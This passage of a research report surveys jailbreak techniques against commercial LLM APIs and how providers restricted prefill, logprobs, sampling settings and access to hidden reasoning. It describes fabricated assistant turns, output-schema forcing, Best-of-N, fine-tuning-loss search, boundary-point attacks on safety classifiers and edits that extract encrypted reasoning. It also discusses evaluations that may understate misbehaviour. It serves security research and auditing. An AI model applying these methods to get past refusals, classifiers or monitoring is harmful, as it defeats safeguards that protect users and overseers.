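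| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. With the most effective version, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Warning it in advance raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but also increased how often it dropped its own earlier answers from 1% to 12%.

The results for reasoning are also partly an artefact of how the text was inserted. Customers couldn't write into Claude's real reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put a visible reasoning tag at the start of its reply. Claude rarely writes that tag when answering a casual question. In 97% of its explanations of how it had spotted these insertions, Claude mentioned an odd structure such as the tag.

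A model's ability to recognise inserted text can distort tests that start it on a course of misconduct and measure how often it carries on. Suppose a model continues 40% of the time when it takes the text as its own, but 5% when it recognises the text as inserted. If it recognises half of the insertions, the measured rate will be 22.5%. In real use, any misconduct would be the model's own, so the relevant rate would be 40%, and the developer would think the model safer than it is.

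Wang and colleagues found signs of this problem in realistic tests. When they asked Opus 4.5 about transcripts containing misaligned actions, it denied producing 88% of them. They had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had produced, so they couldn't measure false alarms. False alarms can be common, since Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful sessions on a set of programming tasks. Anthropic's tests of reckless behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview also continued recorded sessions, so they could have the same problem if another model wrote part of the text.

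Discarding only the replies in which a model says the text is not its own would miss other affected replies. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the change, but Opus 4.5 often resisted inserted text without reporting it. Making the text look more natural should help. When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5. In another case, testing software had added hidden tags to some messages, and removing them changed the results substantially.

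### Access for auditors

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than text-only access. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. With text alone, auditors also can't study a model separately from its filters, which made the 2025 prefill results for Claude hard to interpret. Access to token probabilities would let auditors run guided searches for failures.

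*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text-only access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access shows how the system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design, and carries less risk than stronger access. The disagreement with those who want stronger access is smaller than it sounds, because the two kinds of access measure different things. A text-only test of a current Claude model measures what a customer could get from it today, while a prefill test measures how well the model's refusal training would hold up if the classifiers failed or somebody stole the weights. Anthropic's customers mostly need the first measurement, but a regulator deciding how well a company must guard its weights would need the second.

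The security risk is a good reason not to give everyone stronger access, but a developer could still give it to vetted researchers. Casper and colleagues propose secure research sites, legal agreements like those that auditors sign in other industries, and APIs that let auditors run any procedure on a model without copying its weights. Prefill and logprobs should be easier to grant than any of this, because Anthropic still runs prefill for some older models and neither feature requires the weights to leave the company's servers. A developer could log each researcher's requests and cap their number, which would make it harder to use logprobs to copy the model's last layer.

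Developers had not gone that far when Casper and colleagues reviewed the existing arrangements in January 2024. Some voluntarily gave outside auditors access, and OpenAI ran a Preparedness Challenge and a Red Teaming Network to get outside help with its evaluations. As far as the public knew, these efforts offered only text access and limited documentation, without prefill or logprobs.

It is less clear what access selected testers have now. Anthropic's list of outside testers for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't show whether they could use prefill. Four of the six researchers on the prefill awareness study work at one of those testers, the UK AI Security Institute. Yet the team chose its eight main models from those that accepted a prefill through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models. At least for that study, the team seems to have relied on access available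 to any customer.

A vetted programme would also let the developer decide who can check its claims. Li, Phuong and Tan say that anyone with standard access to the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs can reproduce their experiments. That access would not be enough to reproduce a prefill test on a new Claude model.

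## What have developers restricted, what have they kept, and why?

Anthropic stopped accepting prefills on new Claude models in February 2026. OpenAI had begun limiting its API more than two years earlier. Its limits mostly applied to logprobs, because it never offered prefill on its GPT-4 chat models.

### OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens. In December 2023, it began returning them for replies on its chat endpoint. That month, Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI that logprobs combined with logit bias exposed part of its models' weights. On 3 March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned.

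This order of events makes it fairly clear that the March change was meant to stop customers from copying the weights. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a response to their attack, and they report that Google changed its API as well. Jailbreak searches became harder only as a side effect.

OpenAI kept returning logprobs after that, including for GPT-4.1 mini in 2025, when Zhang, Ding and colleagues used them to guide a search. The published attacks covered so far don't show whether OpenAI's reasoning models, up to GPT-6, return logprobs or accept a logit bias.

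Even if they do, random search should work less well on a reasoning model, because its chain of thought differs from one query to the next. Suppose these differences make the target word's logprob vary with a standard deviation of 2. By the formula for noisy logprobs, an attacker would need to send each prompt about 2,200 times to detect an improvement of 0.1, paying for a chain of thought each time.

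Google also kept logprobs. By 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash returned them for the five most likely tokens. A short list is fairly safe against weight extraction as long as customers can't use logit bias to change which tokens are on it. However, five tokens were still enough for the JULI attack to choose from.

Some providers also kept prefill. DeepSeek documented it as a beta feature in 2025, but anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek V3, so blocking prefill in the API would have stopped few attackers. Google keeps Gemini's weights secret, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash accepted prefills through OpenRouter in the prefill awareness study of June 2026.

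### Why Anthropic ended prefill

Anthropic had promoted prefill for years. In its mid-2025 guide to the feature, Anthropic still called it a "unique ability" of Claude's users and wrote that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" the model's performance. But prefill didn't work with extended thinking, the setting in which Claude reasons at length before it answers, according to the guide's Chinese version, *預填 Claude 的回應以獲得更好的輸出控制*.

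Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, doesn't support prefill. Anthropic mentioned this in one sentence of the release note and gave no reason there. Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February with the same restriction. A request to either model that ends with a partial assistant message returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request.

By March, Anthropic had explained in its prompting guide that its models had become so capable, and so good at following instructions, that most uses no longer needed prefill. It still gave this reason in November. This explains why Anthropic expected customers to manage without prefill, but not why it removed a working feature that many customers had built into their programs.

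Security is an obvious possible reason for removing prefill. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguishes "full-turn prefill", a fabricated turn, from "partial-turn prefill", which is ordinary prefill, and calls partial-turn prefill more powerful. So Anthropic knew that it was removing the stronger technique, but it doesn't give this as its reason in the card's section on behavioural testing.

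The timing also fits a more technical explanation. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide when and how much to reason. Prefill had never worked with extended thinking. On a model that always thinks first, the customer's opening words would have to skip the reasoning or wait until it had finished. That could explain why later models that always think, such as Claude Fable 5, reject prefill. It doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.6 does, because thinking was off by default on that model, and Anthropic could have kept prefill for requests without thinking, as it had on earlier models.

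Anthropic left prefill available on Opus 4.5, the previous model in the same line, and let customers keep adding fabricated turns on every model. This is some evidence against an urgent security motive for removing prefill. But removing a feature from an existing model would have immediately broken customers' programs, so Anthropic may have cared about security and still waited for a new release. Security and the move to thinking models probably both contributed to the removal.

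### How the change affected Anthropic's own tests

The end of public prefill also changed how Anthropic scored Opus 4.6. In its automated behavioural audit, one model acts as an investigator and can write messages, invent tool results and prefill the tested model's replies. Anthropic ran about 2,400 investigations per model, based on around 770 scenarios. It let the investigator keep using prefill on Opus 4.6 because this gave "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself.

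A separate model then scored the transcripts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic told this scorer that behaviour after a prefill gave no opportunity for real-world misuse and so shouldn't count towards many of the measures. Suppose Opus 4.6 and an older model each misbehave in 10 of 100 transcripts, and 5 of those 10 include a prefill. If the scorer counts all 10 for the older model but only the 5 without a prefill for Opus 4.6, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be half as high for Opus 4.6, although the two models behave identically.

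The actual effect was probably much smaller, because Anthropic also told the investigator to use fewer prefills and more fabricated turns with every model it compared. The scoring rule makes sense for judging what customers can do through the API, but not what someone with stolen weights could do.

The system card reports scores for "full-turn prefill susceptibility", meaning concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted harmful turns in the model's voice. Claude Sonnet 5's card reported a small regression in "prefill susceptibility". If Anthropic used the same measure there, the regression concerns fabricated turns. Customers can still write such turns, so the block on prefill wouldn't protect against them.

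### Older Claude models

Anthropic's rule applies to new models, so prefill disappears from its API as the company retires older ones. Between February and August 2026, it retired six models that predated the rule.

| Date in 2026 | Models retired from Anthropic's API |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 20 April | Claude Haiku 3 |
| 15 June | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 |
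| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 |

That left Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic had announced no retirements as of early September. By late November, Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the three still listed as a current model in Anthropic's prompting guide. Every other model on that list rejects prefills, as does Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5.

Some retired models remain accessible. When Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 from its own API, the model stayed available on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic also invited researchers to request continued access to five of the six retired models (all but Haiku 3) through its External Researcher Access Program. An approved researcher could presumably repeat the 2025 prefill tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the results wouldn't show how newer models respond.

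### Claude on other companies' platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, but the available evidence suggests that attackers can't use them to prefill a new model's response. On Amazon Bedrock, a developer's prefilled request failed on a newer model and worked again after the developer switched back to Sonnet 4.5.

Some developers on Google's platform ran into the restriction without trying to prefill anything. The user report *Bug* describes conversations in Antigravity, a Google coding tool, that worked for several turns and then failed with a prefill error on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The user suspected that Antigravity had left an assistant message at the end of the conversation. A second report, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, from June 2026, quotes the error: "This model does not support assistant message prefill." A program that builds conversations automatically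 can produce a prefill by mistake, and older models would have continued from it.

Databricks, a data company that resells access to Claude, caused some confusion about where the restriction comes from. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a customer, cormierjohn, asked why Databricks rejected a prefill about the capital of France on Opus 4.7. A Databricks employee answered that the company's own server blocked the request before it reached Claude, and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic.

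That advice wouldn't have worked for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's own API rejects prefills on every model from 4.6 on. The error message was also identical to the one users saw on Google's platform. Databricks may well have had its own check, but removing it wouldn't have made prefill work on this model.

The rule should also apply on Microsoft's Foundry platform, since Anthropic describes it as a property of the models and exempts no platform.

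### Sampling settings and forced tool calls

Anthropic also restricted three sampling settings in 2026. Starting with Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, its API returned an error if a customer changed the temperature, `top_k` or `top_p`. `top_k` limits the sampler to the k most likely tokens, and `top_p` limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, and removed the three settings from its Python library in August. Anthropic gave no reason in the release notes.

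This change probably did little to stop jailbreaks, because attackers can still repeat a request. In Chouldechova and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, repeating requests helped attackers much more than changing the decoding settings did.

Watermarking is another possible motive. Since September, text from Claude Fable 5.1 has carried an Anthropic watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as the model's output. Many text watermarks work by slightly changing how the sampler picks tokens, so they are easier to apply if customers can't change the sampler. But the restriction came more than four months before the watermark, and Anthropic's release notes don't connect the two.

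On 1 September, Anthropic also ended forced tool choice on Fable 5.1. A tool is a function that the customer describes to the model, such as one that looks up an order, and the model uses it by writing a structured request. Forced tool choice required the reply to contain such a request. This constrained the form of the reply, as a prefill can, but the customer didn't write any of the reply's words.

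Opus 5.5 has the same restriction, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. This is probably because both models always think before replying, and a forced tool call would skip that step. Customers can still guarantee that a tool request follows a schema, but Anthropic now tells them to get the model to use a tool by explaining in the prompt when it applies.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

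Anthropic has been much more open about why it restricts access to Claude's reasoning. It wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. A model's chain of thought is especially useful for this because it shows how the model reached an answer. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic never returned the raw reasoning and provided a summary only if the customer asked for one. It also added a refusal category for attempts to extract the reasoning.

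The API still has to carry Claude's reasoning from one turn to the next. It sends the customer encrypted thinking blocks with each reply, and the customer returns them with the next message. The customer can't read the blocks, but Anthropic's server decrypts them so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how this design exposed the reasoning. Suppose a customer asks Claude to solve a scheduling puzzle and gets back an answer with an encrypted block. The customer then rewrites the messages before the block and sends everything back. With the right changes, Claude could decrypt its reasoning and print it in the reply. Anthropic describes such editing as a common technique in large-scale distillation, often run through thousands of fake accounts.

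The new rule, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, requires the system prompt, tools and earlier messages to be the same as when Claude produced the block. If any of these has changed, the API returns an error. Customers can instead have the affected blocks removed, so that Claude answers without the reasoning they contained. Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, and then extended it to all accounts on two later models.

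| Model | Rule applies to new accounts | Rule applies to older accounts | Only the same or a linked account can reuse the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic gives two reasons for limiting thinking blocks to the account that produced them. The blocks can contain private information, so without the limit a leaked transcript could reveal more than its visible text. The limit also prevents distillers from collecting blocks with one account and continuing with another after Anthropic bans the first. If a customer sends a block that an unlinked account produced, the API removes it and processes the rest of the request.

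Anthropic also limits which models can read a reasoning block. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5, Fable 5 and earlier Claude models, but those models can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning. Without this limit, a distiller could give a stronger model's reasoning to an older model with weaker safeguards and ask the older model to reveal it.

Under the rule, an ordinary developer's program can now get an error if it shortens a long conversation to save money, inserts reminders into earlier messages or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers replacements, including a way to summarise older turns on its own servers, and warns that removing thinking blocks can make Claude use many more tokens.

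Preserved thinking does little against the jailbreaks covered so far. It compares a conversation with its earlier version, so it can only detect edits made before an existing thinking block. If an attacker invents a whole conversation, including the assistant turns, there is no thinking block to check. A customer can also leave the history unchanged and add a new message asking Claude to print its reasoning. Anthropic relies on a separate classifier to reject that request.

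### The claimed reduction in distillation

On 12 October, Anthropic claimed that its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and made it harder to use proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. It said the Chinese developer Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while building its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

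Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and the news report mentions no outside check. A company can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller than the claimed 90% to 99%. Suppose distillers took 100 billion tokens before the change, all of which Anthropic detected, and the detected amount then fell to between 1 and 10 billion. If they also took 20 billion tokens using a new method that Anthropic didn't notice, the true reduction would be only 70% to 79%.

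The figure also combines several measures, so it doesn't show how much preserved thinking contributed. Anthropic described its safety system as about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and gave a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The claim covers only hidden reasoning, so it doesn't show how well Claude resists jailbreaks.

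### What each API still offers

Because of the restrictions, the status of the four features differs by company. The Claude rows below describe late 2026, and the other two rows describe the latest versions used in the research discussed so far. A dash means that none of the attacks covered so far used that feature on that model.

| Model | Prefill | Logprobs | Logit bias | Raw completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
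| Claude 4.6 and later | Rejected | Not offered | Not offered | Deprecated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Not offered | Not offered | Deprecated |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | Not offered | Up to 20 tokens | Offered, with no effect on logprobs | Not offered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025–26) | Accepted through OpenRouter | Top five tokens | – | – |

OpenAI and Google have released newer models than GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so we can't infer from these two rows which API features the companies offer on their current models.

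Anthropic now gives customers the least control of the three on its newest models, although it once promoted prefill the most. But in May 2026, it gave Opus 4.8 customers more control by letting them add system messages partway through a conversation. Previously, they could give system instructions only at the start.

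## Do other features do the same job once these are closed?

An attacker who loses prefill, logprobs or logit bias can often get a similar effect from other features. Most chat APIs still accept earlier assistant turns that the customer wrote, several accept a schema that fixes part of the reply, and every API shows whether a request succeeded. The number of requests needed can range from one to replace a prefill to hundreds of thousands to replace a numerical score.

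### Fabricated turns

Chat APIs usually keep no memory between calls, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation each time, and the server treats the assistant's messages as the model's own. Someone could send the model that won't reveal film endings a conversation in which the assistant has already discussed the last scene and offered to say more. The new user message then accepts the offer.

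*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) tested a fabricated turn on 11 sensitive tasks, with five tries per task and every output checked by hand. At least one try worked on 10 of the tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9 for GPT-4.5 and 6 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. No try worked on either of two Llama 2 models. Some tasks were mild, such as a rant about inflation full of swear words, and the paper gives no results for the same requests without the fabricated turn. The counts therefore show that the method is easy, but not how much the fabricated turn contributed.

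A fabricated turn seems to be weaker than a prefill, as it was in the interrogations of Claude Sonnet 4. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imitated a prefill by putting an agreeable opening in an earlier assistant turn and asking the model to continue. With one try per AdvBench request, the attack worked on 13% or 23% of requests for GPT-4o, depending on the judge. It worked on at least 57% for Llama 3 8B but on less than 2% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and Meng and colleagues suspect that developers had trained against the attack. It still worked on more than 90% for Gemma 2 9B.

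Their second method did better on GPT-4o, with 53% or 74%. It gave the model a harmless-looking text exercise to complete before answering. They had found that two Llama models were more likely to produce an agreeable opening after harmless text. Both methods also replaced the system prompt and added other invented turns, so the figures don't measure the effect of the fabricated opening alone.

An attacker can partly make up for the weakness of a fabricated turn by inventing many of them. *Abhinav Pola's Shortform* describes an informal test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which Pola placed 100 invented exchanges before questions about hazardous biology. The model answered 98.5% of the questions. When Pola typed the exchanges as plain text with role labels, it answered none. This is an undated forum post about one old model, but the contrast suggests that much of the effect comes from the genuine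 role markers, which the server adds.

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures in *ContextualJailbreak*. They used a language model to evolve whole invented dialogues, each sent in one API call. Their search succeeded on 90% of 50 requests against gpt-oss-120b, and they then sent the 40 most harmful attacks unchanged to closed models.

| Model | Share of the 40 attacks that worked |
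|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

Both Claude models reject prefills, so these results are some evidence of how vulnerable the models remain after Anthropic's change. The low success rates are encouraging, but the attacks were built for another company's model. An attacker who ran the same search against Claude would probably do better, though we can't tell from these results by how much.

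Russinovich and Salem suggest that providers either store each conversation on their own servers, which is expensive at scale, or sign every reply cryptographically so that the server can detect an assistant message the model never wrote. Anthropic's rule on preserved thinking does something similar for hidden reasoning. Checking ordinary messages this way would break programs that teach a model by showing it sample answers. It also wouldn't stop Crescendo, an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer through a real conversation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues measured a 56% success rate for Crescendo on gpt-oss-120b.

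### Output schemas

Structured outputs, which Anthropic recommends in place of prefill for fixed formats, can also put words in the model's reply. If the schema allows only a set $A$ of tokens at some position, and $P(i)$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$P'(i) = \frac{P(i)}{\sum_{j \in A} P(j)}$$

If $A$ contains a single token, that token's probability becomes 1, however low it was before. In the film example, the model gave "In" a probability of 0.01%. A schema that permits only "In the last scene" as a field's value would make the model write those words every time.

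Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, used the output schema to force harmful text into replies while the prompt itself stayed harmless. The simple version of the attack worked on 95.8% to 100% of AdvBench requests across nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A filter that checked only the prompt made no difference, but one that checked the schema cut the average success rate on those three commercial models from 95.8% to 7.9% across five request sets.

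A second version divided the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither half looked harmful. Without a filter, its average success rate was 94.3% on GPT-5 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a guard that read both halves together, the average was still 75.8% on GPT-4o. These figures are less informative about schemas than those for the simple version, because the model also has to reassemble a disguised request. Attackers can disguise requests in ordinary prompts too, so some of the success may have little to do with constrained decoding.

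A forced field resembles a prefill because both make the model continue from text it didn't generate, and Zhang, Li and colleagues explain their results with the same shallow-alignment hypothesis. But a prefill can stop mid-sentence, while the forced text in JSON is a complete value. The model then fills in another field, where it can still decline or give a safe answer. When the researchers examined token probabilities in the open-weight Phi-3.5-MoE, forced text removed outright refusals but left safe answers quite likely.

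In some ways, a schema gives the attacker more control than a prefill. It can fix text at several places in the reply and rule out the tokens that would start a refusal or end the reply early. That makes it a stronger form of the logit-bias ban. On Phi-3.5-MoE, requiring JSON roughly halved the probability of refusal even before the attackers forced any text.

Training Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal state when harmful content begins to form, cut the success rate of the simple schema attack from 84% to 32%. Valid output on harmless schemas hardly changed. When the attackers added a jailbreak prompt found by another method, the attack's success rate rose to 78%.

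Zhang, Li and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic's API offered no constrained decoding of this kind when they chose their models. Anthropic has since added it. The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI and Google in early 2025 but couldn't see what either company changed inside its systems, so the success rates may not hold today.

### Decoding settings

Like logit bias, temperature and other sampling settings change how an API picks tokens. Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies these settings, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) still cites it as evidence that such changes alone can substantially increase harmful replies. But when Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack on Llama 2, they found that much of its apparent strength came from having hundreds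 of replies to choose from.

Temperature alone can have some effect on safety. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing `top_p` or `top_k` made no significant difference.

An attacker mainly needs varied attempts, which an API can't prevent by fixing the sampler. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help only if they differ, which requires randomness in either the prompt or the system under attack. An attacker who loses access to the temperature setting can still randomize the prompt.

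In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each harmful request many times with random capital letters, scrambled words and small typing errors until one copy got a harmful answer. With 500 tries, this got harmful answers to 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording did, depending on the model. At temperature zero, repeating the original wording barely helped.

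### A training loss in place of logprobs

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, and the service reports a loss that measures how well the model predicted each desired reply. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to get scores from Google's Gemini models.

The attacker submits a prompt with the reply they want and sets the learning rate close to zero. The learning rate controls how much training changes the model, so the model stays practically the same, but the service still reports a loss. This loss should be roughly the quantity that GCG minimises.

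In the film example, the four words "In the last scene" had a combined logprob of −10.8, so an ideal service would report a loss of 10.8, or 2.7 if it averaged over the tokens. The service would score those words even if none were among the model's likely choices, unlike a top-k list. It would work like the old `echo` option on OpenAI's completion endpoint.

Google's service didn't publish its exact formula for the loss, and it returned the losses in shuffled order. Labunets and colleagues showed by experiment that the loss was noisy but useful, and they designed the training set so that they could roughly work out which loss belonged to which prompt. Their search succeeded on 65% to 82% of a prompt-injection benchmark, depending on the Gemini model. Prompt injection is a different task from defeating refusals, so these figures don't show how well the method would work for jailbreaks.

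Researchers told Google about the fine-tuning attack in November 2024. In April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate and required at least four examples in each training batch, so that a customer could no longer match a loss to a single prompt. This took some control away from developers who fine-tune with small learning rates. Google's Gemini models also returned the top five logprobs in 2025, so an attacker who could no longer use the loss may still have had another numerical score to work with.

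### Searching with text or a single bit

Best-of-N needs no numbers from the API. Hughes and colleagues ran it on 159 requests and read every reply that their judge marked as harmful. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 tries, the rates were 50% and 41%, and the GPT-4o run cost $9. They counted a reply as a success if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if the answer was incomplete, which is more lenient than the 10-out-of-10 rule in the 2024 logprob study.

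Each additional try gives less than the last. Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate at $N$ tries with

$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The two Claude figures imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so going from 10,000 tries to 100,000 would raise the success rate from 78% to about 88%. That extrapolation is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, and argues that an apparent change in the trend at large $N$ could result from fitting it to small sets of requests.

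Attackers can also combine substitutes. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N needed about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% attack success rate, but only 274 when Hughes and colleagues put many invented question-and-answer examples before each request.

The rewriting attack TAP also needs only text and takes far fewer queries. Wu and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 94% on GPT-4o with about 30 queries. But Zhang, Li and colleagues measured 24.4% for TAP on the same model family, with no added guard. The request sets, judges and model versions may all differ, and a query count means little when success rates vary this much.

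Safety classifiers give an attacker even less feedback, because the attacker learns only whether the system blocked the request. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be enough. Most small changes to an attack leave it blocked, so a plain search gives the attacker no information about which changes help. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, first tested changes on easier versions of the blocked text, then on gradually harder ones. They chose versions so close to the classifier's limit that a slight improvement in the attack would change some of the classifier's decisions.

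The researchers attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the classifier that reads requests to GPT-5. Both attacks produced a string that also worked on harmful biology questions the search hadn't used. Claude's answers scored an average of 25.5% on a rubric of technical details, excluding empty replies, and 68% when the researchers added simple follow-ups such as asking again. GPT-5's answers scored 75.6%. The researchers got past the main models' refusal training with a separate jailbreak that people had found by hand, so the search replaced logprobs only for attacking the classifiers.

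| Attack | What each query reveals | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a reused suffix, Llama 3 8B | A logprob | Usually under 200 per request | 100% |
| Best-of-N, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The reply's text | Up to 100 per request | 41% |
| Best-of-N, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The reply's text | Up to 10,000 per request | 78% |
| Boundary points, Claude's classifiers | Blocked or not | 660,000 once | One string for many questions |
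| Boundary points, GPT-5's input classifier | Blocked or not | 800,000 once | One string for many questions |

The table's rows involve different targets, so they don't show exactly how many more queries an attacker needs without logprobs. Zhang, Li and colleagues list logprob search at about 10,000 queries, which is closer to its upper limit than to the number it usually needs on Llama 3 8B. The table still suggests that an attacker with less feedback needs more queries, sometimes thousands of times more.

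### Redirected or slowed down?

The view that attackers just switch to another feature when one is closed fits prefill fairly well. They can use a fabricated turn or a schema instead. The results for GPT-4o and the newer Claude models suggest that these substitutes may be less effective than a prefill, but each takes about one request, needs no search and leaves no long trail of failed attempts.

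The opposite view, that closing a feature makes attacks slower and easier to notice, fits logprobs better. The search against Claude's classifiers cost only $330, which would deter very few people, but the blocked requests are a bigger obstacle. If the classifier had blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the provider banned an account after 100 blocks, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans, and say that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access. They recommend monitoring for patterns across many requests, because checking requests one at a time is unlikely to stop the attack.

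That protection has limits too. Anthropic says distillers have run thousands of fake accounts, so a well-funded attacker could perhaps do the same. If the string works on other questions, the attacker pays for the search only once and can then share the string. A provider could block the string, but only after finding it. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method and withheld some of the details, and experienced engineers who tried to rebuild it from the paper still had substantial work to do.

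To decide between the two views, researchers would have to attack the same model with a feature open and with it closed, using the same requests and the same judge. The attackers would need to be free to adapt in both cases. If $C_{\text{open}}(s)$ and $C_{\text{closed}}(s)$ are the numbers of queries needed to reach a success rate $s$, the useful result is the ratio

$$R(s) = \frac{C_{\text{closed}}(s)}{C_{\text{open}}(s)}$$

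Suppose attackers can get a model to comply with half of their harmful requests using 10 queries each when prefill is available. If they need 20 queries each without it, closing prefill has mostly just changed their method. If they need 10,000 and the provider flags most of those, closing it has made the attack much harder. Researchers should therefore count flags and bans as well as queries.

None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison in full. Andriushchenko and colleagues came closest in 2024 by attacking seven Claude models with and without prefill. Losing prefill would have stopped their attack on Claude 3 Opus but barely reduced its success on four other models, so the answer can differ between models from the same company. The answer also depends on what the attacker already has. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the suffix they had found on GPT-4 worked on 96% of requests at the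 first try, while Best-of-N, which didn't build on an earlier attack, succeeded on 41% of a different set of requests in 100 tries.

Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts prefills, so outside researchers could run the full comparison on it by letting only one of two teams of attackers use the feature.
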